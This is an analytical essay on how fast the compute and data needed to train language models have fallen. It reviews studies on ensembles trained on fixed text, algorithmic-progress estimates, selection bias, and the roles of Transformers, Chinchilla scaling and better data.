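The essayist Gwern argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that the number of bits reaching the eye is a poor guide to how much there is to learn, because most of what the eye sees is predictable from the moment before, as when someone sits looking at a screen. Gwern adds that training on images as well as text hasn't much changed how fast models improve with data. Gwern also reports that deaf and blind people often do worse on language tests, but that their ability to solve unfamiliar problems is often normal. This is good evidence against sensory volume as the main explanation. It is weaker evidence against prior knowledge in general, because a blind child still learns about objects and people through touch and talk.

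### Larger models and imagined practice

Larger models learn more from each token. If synapses count as parameters, the brain is about 15 times the rumoured size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to the LessWrong post. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a model ten times larger than Chinchilla could reach the same loss with about 390 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. This cuts the data 3.6-fold, but takes 2.8 times as much training compute and ten times as much compute per answer. Even an infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens, so for models trained this way, size alone can reduce data at most about sevenfold, far short of 100,000-fold.

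Game-playing programs can learn from less data by predicting how a game will respond and using those predictions to plan their moves. EfficientZero V2, which the LessWrong post describes, used this method to beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of real play. On one of the other games, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for a person.

Byrnes doubts that simulated practice narrows the gap with people. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, trained on 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest, he would still count all 40 million. A person who replays a chess game mentally takes in little else during that time, so imagined practice also uses up part of a limited lifetime.

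### Training on a fixed amount of text

Developers have a practical reason to care about data even if compute is plentiful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) starts from figures that put the annual growth of web text at about 3% and that of pre-training compute at about fourfold. The researchers asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text, or about 150 million words, and no limit on compute.

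Repeating the training text helps only up to a point. After too many passes, a model with 300 million parameters began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting new text. Making the model larger didn't solve this, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation, solved the problem. The larger models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, performance kept improving with model size, and the models made 8 to 16 passes over the text.

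Kim and colleagues then trained several models from different random starts and averaged their predictions. Such an ensemble probably helps because each model picks up somewhat different patterns. One well-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times as much text, and five such models together did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much. The headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

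Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, because every member has to process every token. To reduce this, the researchers had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of the generated and original text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and takes an eighth of the computation to run.

Their fitted curves suggest that the savings would persist with more text, but the largest dataset they tested had 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the amount used to train a large open-weight model.

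Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open competition to reach the lowest loss on unseen text after training on the same 100 million tokens. In March 2026, Q Labs reported that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched the loss that standard training would reach with a billion tokens, ten times as much data.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) raised the saving to 12.9-fold without training every member of the ensemble from scratch. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, and saved a copy of the model every two passes. Each new copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before. Finally, they combined the copies' predictions, using fitted weights that favoured copies whose predictions complemented each other. This took 960 passes across all the models, but 256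 passes had already given a saving of about 12-fold.

### The price of a tenfold saving

The March result used far more compute than an ordinary single pass over the 100 million tokens. Q Labs reports that a single pass takes 30 seconds on a machine with eight H100s, a type of data-centre GPU, while the record-setting ensemble took about 44 hours on two such machines.

The fair comparison is with ordinary training on a billion tokens, which should reach about the same loss. Training the same small model on ten times as much text takes ten times as long. If the model also has to be ten times larger, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, training takes 100 times as long.

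| | Ordinary training, 100 million tokens | Ordinary training, 1 billion tokens | Ensemble, 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on one eight-GPU machine | 30 seconds | 5 to 50 minutes | 88 hours |
| Compute relative to the first column | 1 | 10 to 100 | about 10,000 |

The ensemble used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the ordinary method, and a tenth of the text. This is a compute-equivalent gain of 0.001 to 0.01. At the price of Q Labs' first baseline, about $12 for 47 minutes, the ensemble cost around $1,350, while the ordinary run would have cost between $1 and $13.

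According to the LessWrong post, this pattern should hold more widely as developers use up the easy improvements, and training a human-level AI is probably out of reach of the best gaming GPU by a factor of at least 1,000. Byrnes replies that his low estimate rests mainly on how much computation the brain does, and only a little on how few examples it needs. His reply is fair, because experiments like these measure how much computation known methods need, and he expects someone to discover a new one.

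### When less text does mean less compute

Training K models, each with N parameters, for R passes over U different tokens takes 6 × N × K × R × U FLOP. Cutting U tenfold saves compute only if N × K × R grows less than tenfold.

Kim and colleagues also trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised its average score on three maths tests from 30.6% to 34.5%, without processing any more tokens. An ensemble of four models that reread the same text scored 40.4%, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the original way on all 73 billion tokens. Together, the four models process 16 billion tokens per pass, so the ensemble would also have used less training compute than the single model if each member made no more than four passes.

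In an experiment described in the LessWrong post, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of computer-generated patterns, each produced by a hidden rule that the model had to infer. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one without this preparation.

Methods that save data can also be improved to need less compute. In February 2026, a Slowrun ensemble of eight models took 6 hours and 44 minutes to reach a loss of 3.264. By 18 March, according to Q Labs, contestants had changed the model and its training to reach 3.252 in under an hour, using the same text and about a seventh of the compute. Mandal and colleagues likewise needed 56 passes to match an ensemble that had taken 256.

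Data and compute are most closely linked when a model writes its own training examples, as in much reinforcement learning. For a model with N parameters, writing a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N. If a developer keeps only one answer in twenty, each training token takes about 40N FLOP to produce, so most of the compute goes into making the data. A method that learned as much from half as many examples, without extra passes over them, would halve the total compute.

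## How fast has the training compute needed for a given ability fallen?

Most estimates of how fast training methods improve come from data on released models rather than from controlled experiments. Researchers work out how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same scores as older ones. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, reported that published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

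Some studies report a yearly factor and others a halving time, the number of months in which the required compute falls by half. If the required compute halves every 8 months, it halves 12/8 = 1.5 times a year, so it falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. A 60-fold yearly fall is 5.9 halvings, or one about every two months.

After three years, the slower rate would reduce a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP to 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's argument, would take about 1,700 years at full speed to do that much computation. The faster rate would reduce the run to 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the card could do in about nine weeks.

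### Two ways to find the trend

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and then looks for later models that each reached it with less training compute than any earlier one. If the researcher plots these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates, the points should lie near a falling straight line, and its slope is the rate at which the compute needed has fallen.

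Alibaba released the language models Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months apart. The newer one took roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That is a rate of about 40-fold a year. The newer model costs more to use, because it reasons at length before it answers and so writes many more tokens. But the tenfold saving doesn't depend on those tokens, since the two models were about equally good without the extra training that taught them to follow instructions or reason.

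The other method fits a scaling law with a time term. It starts from the Chinchilla law and assumes that better methods make each parameter (N) and each training token (D) worth more every year:

effective N = N × e^(g_N × t)

effective D = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a starting date, and g_N and g_D are growth rates chosen to best predict the losses of real models of many sizes and dates. Since compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. If the two rates add up to 1.04, for instance, effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.04, or about 2.8, each year, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8 months.

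This method can use every model with a known size and date, while the first uses only the few that reached the ability with less compute than any earlier model. But the researcher has to assume a formula, and a wrong formula gives a wrong rate.

### Halving every eight months, 2012 to 2023

The usual starting point is the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which used the scaling-law method. They gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. About 231 models had all the necessary information. Many came from the same papers, so the main analysis used at most three models per paper to avoid counting one idea several times.

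The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. With the version they chose, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. They also concluded that growth in compute had improved language models more than better methods had.

The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months for the time the required compute takes to halve, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. In the published version, Ho and colleagues kept the central estimate of about 8 months but gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. The new interval is far wider even though its confidence level is lower, and its fast end exceeds every headline estimate made since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives the narrower range, citing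 a 2024 study for an improvement of roughly 2-fold to 6-fold a year.

The study covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, so it leaves out the later training that turned text predictors into assistants and then into models that reason through problems.

### Faster estimates for recent models

Models soon get nearly everything right on tests of newer abilities, so no single test covers many years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of ability. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on how far its ability exceeds the test's difficulty, and estimated both together. A model that took only easy tests can be compared with one that took only hard tests because other models took some of each. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

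The researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models to convert gains in ability into compute. Models in the same family differ in size but share their methods and data, so comparing them shows how much extra compute raises ability. On average, ability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the models that set new records for ability, the part of ability that compute didn't explain rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same increase from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so the compute needed for a given ability was falling about 6-fold a year.

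That figure is based on the most capable models, whose makers may have used a lot of compute to make up for ordinary methods. The researchers also tracked the models with the most ability for their compute, which they call the frontier of algorithmic quality. On that frontier, the compute needed for a given ability fell about 9-fold a year, with estimates from 3-fold to 40-fold.

They tried several other methods on much the same data:

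| How the researchers estimated the rate | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama families, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Llama families, most efficient models | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Effect of compute estimated from all models, most capable models | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Effect of compute estimated from all models, most efficient models | 3.5-fold | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Simple regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
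| Cheapest model at a fixed ability | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

The third and fourth rows probably underestimate the gains from better methods. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so comparing models of all dates overstates the effect of compute. The regression in the fifth row is meant to separate the two effects, but compute and methods rise together too closely for it to do so reliably. The central estimates differ more than sevenfold, mostly because they were calculated in different ways.

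Scher's analysis for MIRI used the fixed-score method on models from March 2023 to September 2025. He measured ability with an index that averages ten tests and drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index. On the median line, the training compute needed fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the lines he trusted more gave a 57-fold fall a year, which he rounded to 60. These are rates of catch-up progress, not frontier progress. He expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

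One critic in the comments called the method unreliable but forecast that the compute needed to reach one score would fall about 13-fold in a year. The critic's main reservation was that the drop in compute needed to reach a given test score overstates real progress.

### Why the estimates disagree

Small samples are the most obvious problem. Each of Scher's lines ran through only two to eight models, and one showed the compute needed falling 30,000-fold a year. That line began with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, but training methods had not improved tenfold in that week. The *Rosetta Stone* study mentions a similar case, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute about a month after Grok 4's release. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 240-million-fold.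 Scher removed models one at a time to check whether such outliers explained his result, and most of his lines stayed steep.

Few companies publish how much compute they used, so most of the figures are outside estimates. Errors in these estimates don't cancel out in the fixed-score method, because a model whose compute is underestimated looks like a new record and pulls the trend line down, while one whose compute is overestimated usually isn't counted. An early version of Scher's analysis estimated that the compute needed fell about 200-fold a year, largely because the database had wrong figures for two models.

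The 2024 study left out post-training, the stages after the main training run, so its rate is probably too low for today's assistants. Scher used scores from finished models but generally counted only their pre-training compute, which makes the gains from post-training appear to need no compute. He thinks this matters little, because post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of his models. Grok 4 was an exception, and the error will grow if more developers use that much compute for post-training. He also scored reasoning models at their highest effort, and training compute doesn't include the extra computation they use on every answer.

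The main *Rosetta Stone* analysis excluded distilled models because their training compute omits that of the larger models they learned from. Scher included them, which is the better choice for measuring catch-up progress because anyone trying to match an old model can use newer ones as teachers. Developers often don't say which of their models are distilled, so no analysis can exclude them all. Adding the known distilled models back changed the *Rosetta Stone* estimate only from 6-fold to 5-fold.

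Developers may also tune models to do well on well-known tests. *Rosetta Stone* checked for this by comparing tests whose results the big developers publish with tests whose results they don't. Models scored 0.12 points higher in ability on the first group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But by the study's own conversion, 0.12 points corresponds to a doubling of compute, so if tuning has become more common, it could account for a noticeable part of the measured progress. Scher's index has a related bias because it includes tasks such as using software tools, which hardly any developer trained for in 2023. This makes the older models look worse than they did on the tests of their day.

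### Better methods and bigger budgets

The scaling-law method has a problem that more data wouldn't solve. The formula in the 2024 study assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can't be right, and that the differences between laboratories may be related to how much compute and data they use.

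If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit will attribute some of the gains from their methods to the data. This overstates the effect of extra data, so each year's improvement seems equivalent to less extra data than it really is, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If laboratories with better methods use less data, perhaps because they can beat their rivals without it, the estimate is too high. Whitfill finds both cases plausible.

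He simulated the effect using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, with a true improvement in data efficiency of 45% a year. The fitted estimate was only 16.5% when better methods tended to be used with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% with the opposite correlation. The exact figures depend on how much he assumes laboratories differ.

Whitfill also suggests that the error could be much larger, and that it makes progress look too fast. When researchers train models with fixed methods, the exponent on data in the Chinchilla law is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 study. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. If the same correction applied to all the estimated progress, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months, and the compute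 needed for a given loss would fall by about 11% a year.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the ninefold figure is poor evidence of how large the selection bias is. The 0.37 describes how fast the penalty for limited data shrinks, excluding the loss no model can avoid. The formulas in the 2024 study generally had no separate term for that unavoidable loss, so their exponent describes how fast the total loss shrinks, which is much slower. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, 1% more data reduces the total loss by about 0.11% for a model with 100 million parameters and a billion training tokens, and by 0.014% for Chinchilla itself. An exponent of 0.04 is within that range, so it could arise without any selection bias. His general point still holds, and it applies to almost any study of released models.

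The *Rosetta Stone* study avoids part of the problem by measuring the effect of compute within model families that share their methods, but its estimate therefore depends on just twelve models. The Llama 3.1 family alone implies that the compute needed fell 20-fold a year among the most capable models, while the Llama 2 family implies 4-fold.

### Estimates from 2026

Two papers from 2026 point to slower progress. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 saved models from 2022 to 2026. They drew a curve near the top of the earlier models' scores for each amount of pre-training compute, then compared it with later models. The curve still fit later models' scores on four of six tests, with an error below 2%. Scores for a given amount of compute kept rising only in mathematical reasoning. This is hard to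 reconcile with the compute needed for every ability falling tenfold each year, unless scores on the other tests were already close to their ceiling.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) combined four earlier estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. This rate is a weaker check than it seems. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the falling price of running models, because he wanted to know how cheaply AI could do research. The rest is split among the 2024 study, a study of image recognition, and an estimate that counts only gains that are the same at every scale. He used neither the *Rosetta Stone* estimate nor Scher's.

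Company leaders have given similar figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the compute needed for a given ability was falling about 4-fold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026.

The broadest review of the evidence is Anson Ho's survey for Epoch AI, also from February 2026. Ho led both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* study, and he calls Whitfill's objection to his work potentially devastating. Counting all of training, including post-training, his best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This corresponds to a halving time of about three and a half months, with an interval of about two months to one year. He adds that he might give different numbers on another day.

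Ho's case for fast progress is that estimates from different methods all show the compute needed falling several-fold a year, and that individual examples agree. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and scored much higher on the exam questions of MMLU. Ho uses the way scores rise with compute to work out a saving of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. That example and most of the other evidence on pre-training support a several-fold annual fall better than a tenfold one. The tenfold figure depends on how much post-training adds, which has the least data.

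### What the trend leaves unexplained

All these studies estimate how much extra compute alone would have improved the models, and attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth left after accounting for increases in labour and capital. The remainder can include gains from new model designs, cleaner text, training on larger models' outputs and practice on the tests, and its size doesn't show how much each contributed.

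The 2024 study tried to separate progress in using parameters from progress in using data. Most of the gain seemed to come from using data better, but Ho's survey reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

These studies also can't show how fast methods would have improved if compute had stopped growing. Compute and methods advanced together, and some methods may improve efficiency more in larger training runs, so part of the measured progress may have come from building bigger models. At 10-fold a year, methods should have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. The two designs don't look different enough to Ho to explain a gain that large, and he suspects that better data and larger scale account for much of it.

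## Which changes produced the training gains, and do they depend on scale?

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions by training small models with and without them. At that scale, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. They attribute most of the rest to two changes that save more compute as training runs get larger. The main rival explanation is that developers found better text to train on.

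### Removing one part at a time

The researchers started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an older alternative, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

Most components made little difference. A newer activation function gave a 1.17× gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×. Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main computation instead of after it gave 1.87×. AdamW, the usual rule for updating parameters, gave 1.67× over a simpler rule. The choice of learning rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

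The gains from separate changes also don't multiply when the changes are combined. The researchers put four older components back into a Transformer at once. Based on multiplying the separate effects, this "retro" Transformer should have needed 3.55 times the compute of the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. An LSTM should have needed 21.7 times as much, but it needed 7.9 times.

Gundlach and colleagues compare swapping one new component for an older one to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. The older components suited each other, so swapping out only one new component makes it look more important than it was. Any estimate that multiplies gains from separate papers has the same problem.

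Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still roughly 290 times too small to explain the training gains.

### Two lines with different slopes

The missing factor could come from scale. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a line to the best results at each level of compute. With C for training compute, the loss above an unavoidable 1.9 was

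Transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

On logarithmic axes these are straight lines, and the Transformer's is steeper, so its advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the researchers lowered the target loss. By these formulas, the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute C grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, so every tenfold increase in C multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

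A hypothetical example shows how this can look like steady progress. Suppose two designs get the same score at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Beyond that, the old design gains 2 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the new one gains 3. A laboratory adopts the new design in 2017, invents nothing afterwards, and increases its compute tenfold every 18 months.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Points gained since 10¹⁶ FLOP | Compute the old design would need (FLOP) | Apparent gain |
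|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10¹⁸ | 6 | 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| 2020 | 10²⁰ | 12 | 10²² | 100 |
| 2023 | 10²² | 18 | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |

Efficiency improves 100-fold in six years, or about 2.2-fold a year, when measured against the old design, but not at all when measured against the new one. The design itself never changes during that time. Gundlach and colleagues find the same with their own fitted lines. The efficiency of one series of ever larger Transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and by 0% a year relative to ordinary Transformers.

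The 2024 study's data can't separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute well, because compute rose so closely with date. One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the study could in principle have separated them, since it included many Transformers of different sizes and dates. If methods hadn't improved, later models would have been no better than earlier ones with the same compute.

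### The gain from Chinchilla scaling

The second scale-dependent change is the switch from Kaplan's split of compute between parameters and text to Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models, assuming that the Chinchilla law is true and that developers had followed Kaplan's rule. By their calculation, the switch reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and the factor grows with the compute budget.

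This figure is probably too high, because the calculation uses the constants Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which were affected by the fitting error. The same calculation with the corrected law gives about 2.4.

Developers also didn't follow the rule closely. For GPT-3's budget, the version of Kaplan's rule used in the calculation gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. GPT-3 had about a third as many parameters and trained on three times as many tokens. Under the corrected law, the best split between parameters and tokens would have reduced the compute OpenAI needed by a factor of only about 1.6.

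For 2023, the researchers estimate gains of 352-fold from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7-fold from Chinchilla scaling and 2.6-fold from everything else, or about 3,360-fold in total. Because gains multiply, the researchers calculate each one's share on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent changes, Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, make up 88% of the total, with Transformers alone making up 72%.

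Many commentators quote a total gain of about 21,400-fold, which comes from an earlier version of the paper. The announcement *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows that this version extrapolated to the larger compute budgets of 2025, which explains only part of the difference from the latest version's total. Extending the latest formulas to 10²³ FLOP gives about 7,000-fold, so the remaining threefold difference comes from revisions to the estimates.

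### How far the lines can be trusted

No Transformer in the experiments used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and no LSTM used more than 10¹⁷, according to Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho describes the paper as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" to reach 10²³. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. The fitted lines imply that matching a retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would take an LSTM about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred million times the compute of any LSTM in the experiments.

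Small errors in the slopes can therefore change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

The statistical error in the slopes is much smaller than 25%, but the researchers worry more about whether they found the best settings for each design. People have spent years tuning Transformers at large scale, and hardly anyone has done so for LSTMs. But all the models read only 128 tokens at a time, which gives a Transformer little chance to benefit from its ability to look back over long passages.

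*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from larger models by re-examining the translation results in the paper that introduced the Transformer. The smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and matched an older system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold gain. The larger one took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and matched one that took 1.2 × 10²¹, a 52-fold gain. The fitted lines predict gains of roughly 90-fold and 170-fold at those scales. Smaller gains were to be expected, since the older systems were the best translators of their day and not plain LSTMs. Still, the results suggest that the gain does grow with scale, but that the fitted lines may overstate its size.

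### Methods that help only large models

Sanderson and colleagues sort inventions into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs. They tested five methods on two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two methods that simplify attention made the smaller model less efficient, with gains of 0.52 and 0.67, where 1 means no change. In the larger model, the gains were 0.96 and 0.93, so the methods did almost no harm.

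They expected the other three methods to help equally at both sizes, but together these gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and only 1.8 in the larger one. By the researchers' own definition, this is also scale dependence, but in the opposite direction. A method that looks good in a small experiment may therefore do little in a large model. The results are also noisy. Both attention methods ended with a lower loss than the standard version in the larger model, which is hard to reconcile with gains below 1.

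In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances produced perhaps 99% of the historical gain, but he doesn't show how he calculated this. His team's estimates of the gain from each method put the share at 86% to 89% on a logarithmic scale. This is close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88%, though the two lists of methods differ.

Forethought used the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to estimate how fast methods would have improved without growth in compute. From 2017 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell 21,400-fold as training runs grew, halving about every 7 months. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have fallen 155-fold, halving about every 13 months.

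The thirteen-month figure is still misleading, because most of the 155-fold gain came at once, with the Transformer. The latest version of the paper estimates that everything other than the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling produced a 2.6-fold gain from 2017 to 2023, or 17% a year. But this estimate leaves out better data and everything developers invented after 2023. Forethought also notes that the gain from mixture of experts probably grows with scale too.

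### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues from his experience in the field that better training data produced most of the gains. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but is far more capable. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 learned from large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, much of it written by other models to teach the skills that people test. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still do better on text that nobody tests models on, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

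He also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of that came from large AI laboratories. He admits he has no detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on many combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They measured ability with ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12, and moving from the 2019 to the 2025 design gave a gain of 3.7.

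Patel and Han's own figures seem to contradict their conclusion that the two gains are mostly independent. If the gains multiplied, changing both would improve efficiency about 44-fold over the six years. Changing both improved it by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, which is about a third as much. The combined gain fell short in much the same way when Gundlach and colleagues combined their components. The finding that data mattered more than design looks more reliable than the estimated size of either gain, at least for small models and tests of this kind.

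Scale dependence is the better explanation for the trend in loss, while data probably explains more of the faster trends in benchmark scores. The 2024 study measured loss, or how well models predict text, on standard collections, and better training data helps only a little with that. Gundlach and colleagues also measured loss. In the LessWrong discussion of Millidge's essay, one of them stressed that their paper doesn't explain broader improvements in ability and that they don't claim data must fill the remaining gap.

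Outsiders often have difficulty telling whether a model's gains came from better methods or better data. A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* noted that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher scored as well on a common-sense test as two open model families from 2023 that used about ten times as much compute. Gopher's designers may have had better methods that they kept private, but they also trained it on about 20 times as much text from books.

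### Filtering helps less at scale

Some of the gain from better data may also shrink as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) found this in models that learn from images and captions. Keeping only the best tenth of the data helped when compute was low. With more compute, the model had to see the same examples dozens of times and learned less from each repeat, until training on the unfiltered data worked better.

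*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found the same for language. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five versions after enough training. Larger models even benefited from extra documents whose words had been shuffled, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

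This doesn't mean that developers should stop filtering now, because the more text there is, the more compute it takes before unfiltered text gives better results. For a full collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that this happens near 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the training compute of Grok 4. Their estimate is another long extrapolation, from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. They also didn't test adding text written to teach specific skills, which is a large part of what Millidge means by better data.

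### Less than tenfold since the Transformer

Steven Byrnes combines the two explanations in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks the Transformer was a very important idea and Chinchilla scaling fixed one real mistake. He estimates that other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have probably produced a gain of less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He separately counts methods for handling long texts, which he thinks are very important but can't quantify.

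One reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six changes, and listed more than a dozen others used in the most advanced Chinese models. A member of the research team replied that the paper covers only inventions up to the first half of 2023. Byrnes had allowed for another factor of about two from untested methods, but that figure is a guess.

He checked his view against nanochat, a small open project by the programmer Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests this split:

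| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better core learning methods | 5 |
| Software that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

Only the second and fourth factors clearly reduce the number of operations. Together they give a 40-fold reduction over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. This is close to Patel and Han's 1.57-fold, but Byrnes chose the factors to show his view could fit the total, so the agreement is weak support. GPT-2 is also small by current standards, so any method that works only at large scale would hardly show up in this comparison.

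Dario Amodei's guess of about 4-fold a year is much higher. According to Byrnes's essay, Amodei wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements, many of about 1.2-fold, some of 2-fold and a few of 10-fold. Byrnes notes that 4-fold a year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which he finds absurd.

He suspects double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of full speed. The company buys more chips, and the figure falls to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. If the company counts this recovery as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same gain twice.

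Several readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average over seven years. His figure may also include improvements in hardware and in how efficiently models run on it. He mentions an older estimate of 1.68-fold a year, says that it leaves those out, and then gives his guess of 4-fold. If his figure does include them, it isn't an estimate of how fast the required number of operations falls, and it needn't conflict with Byrnes's.

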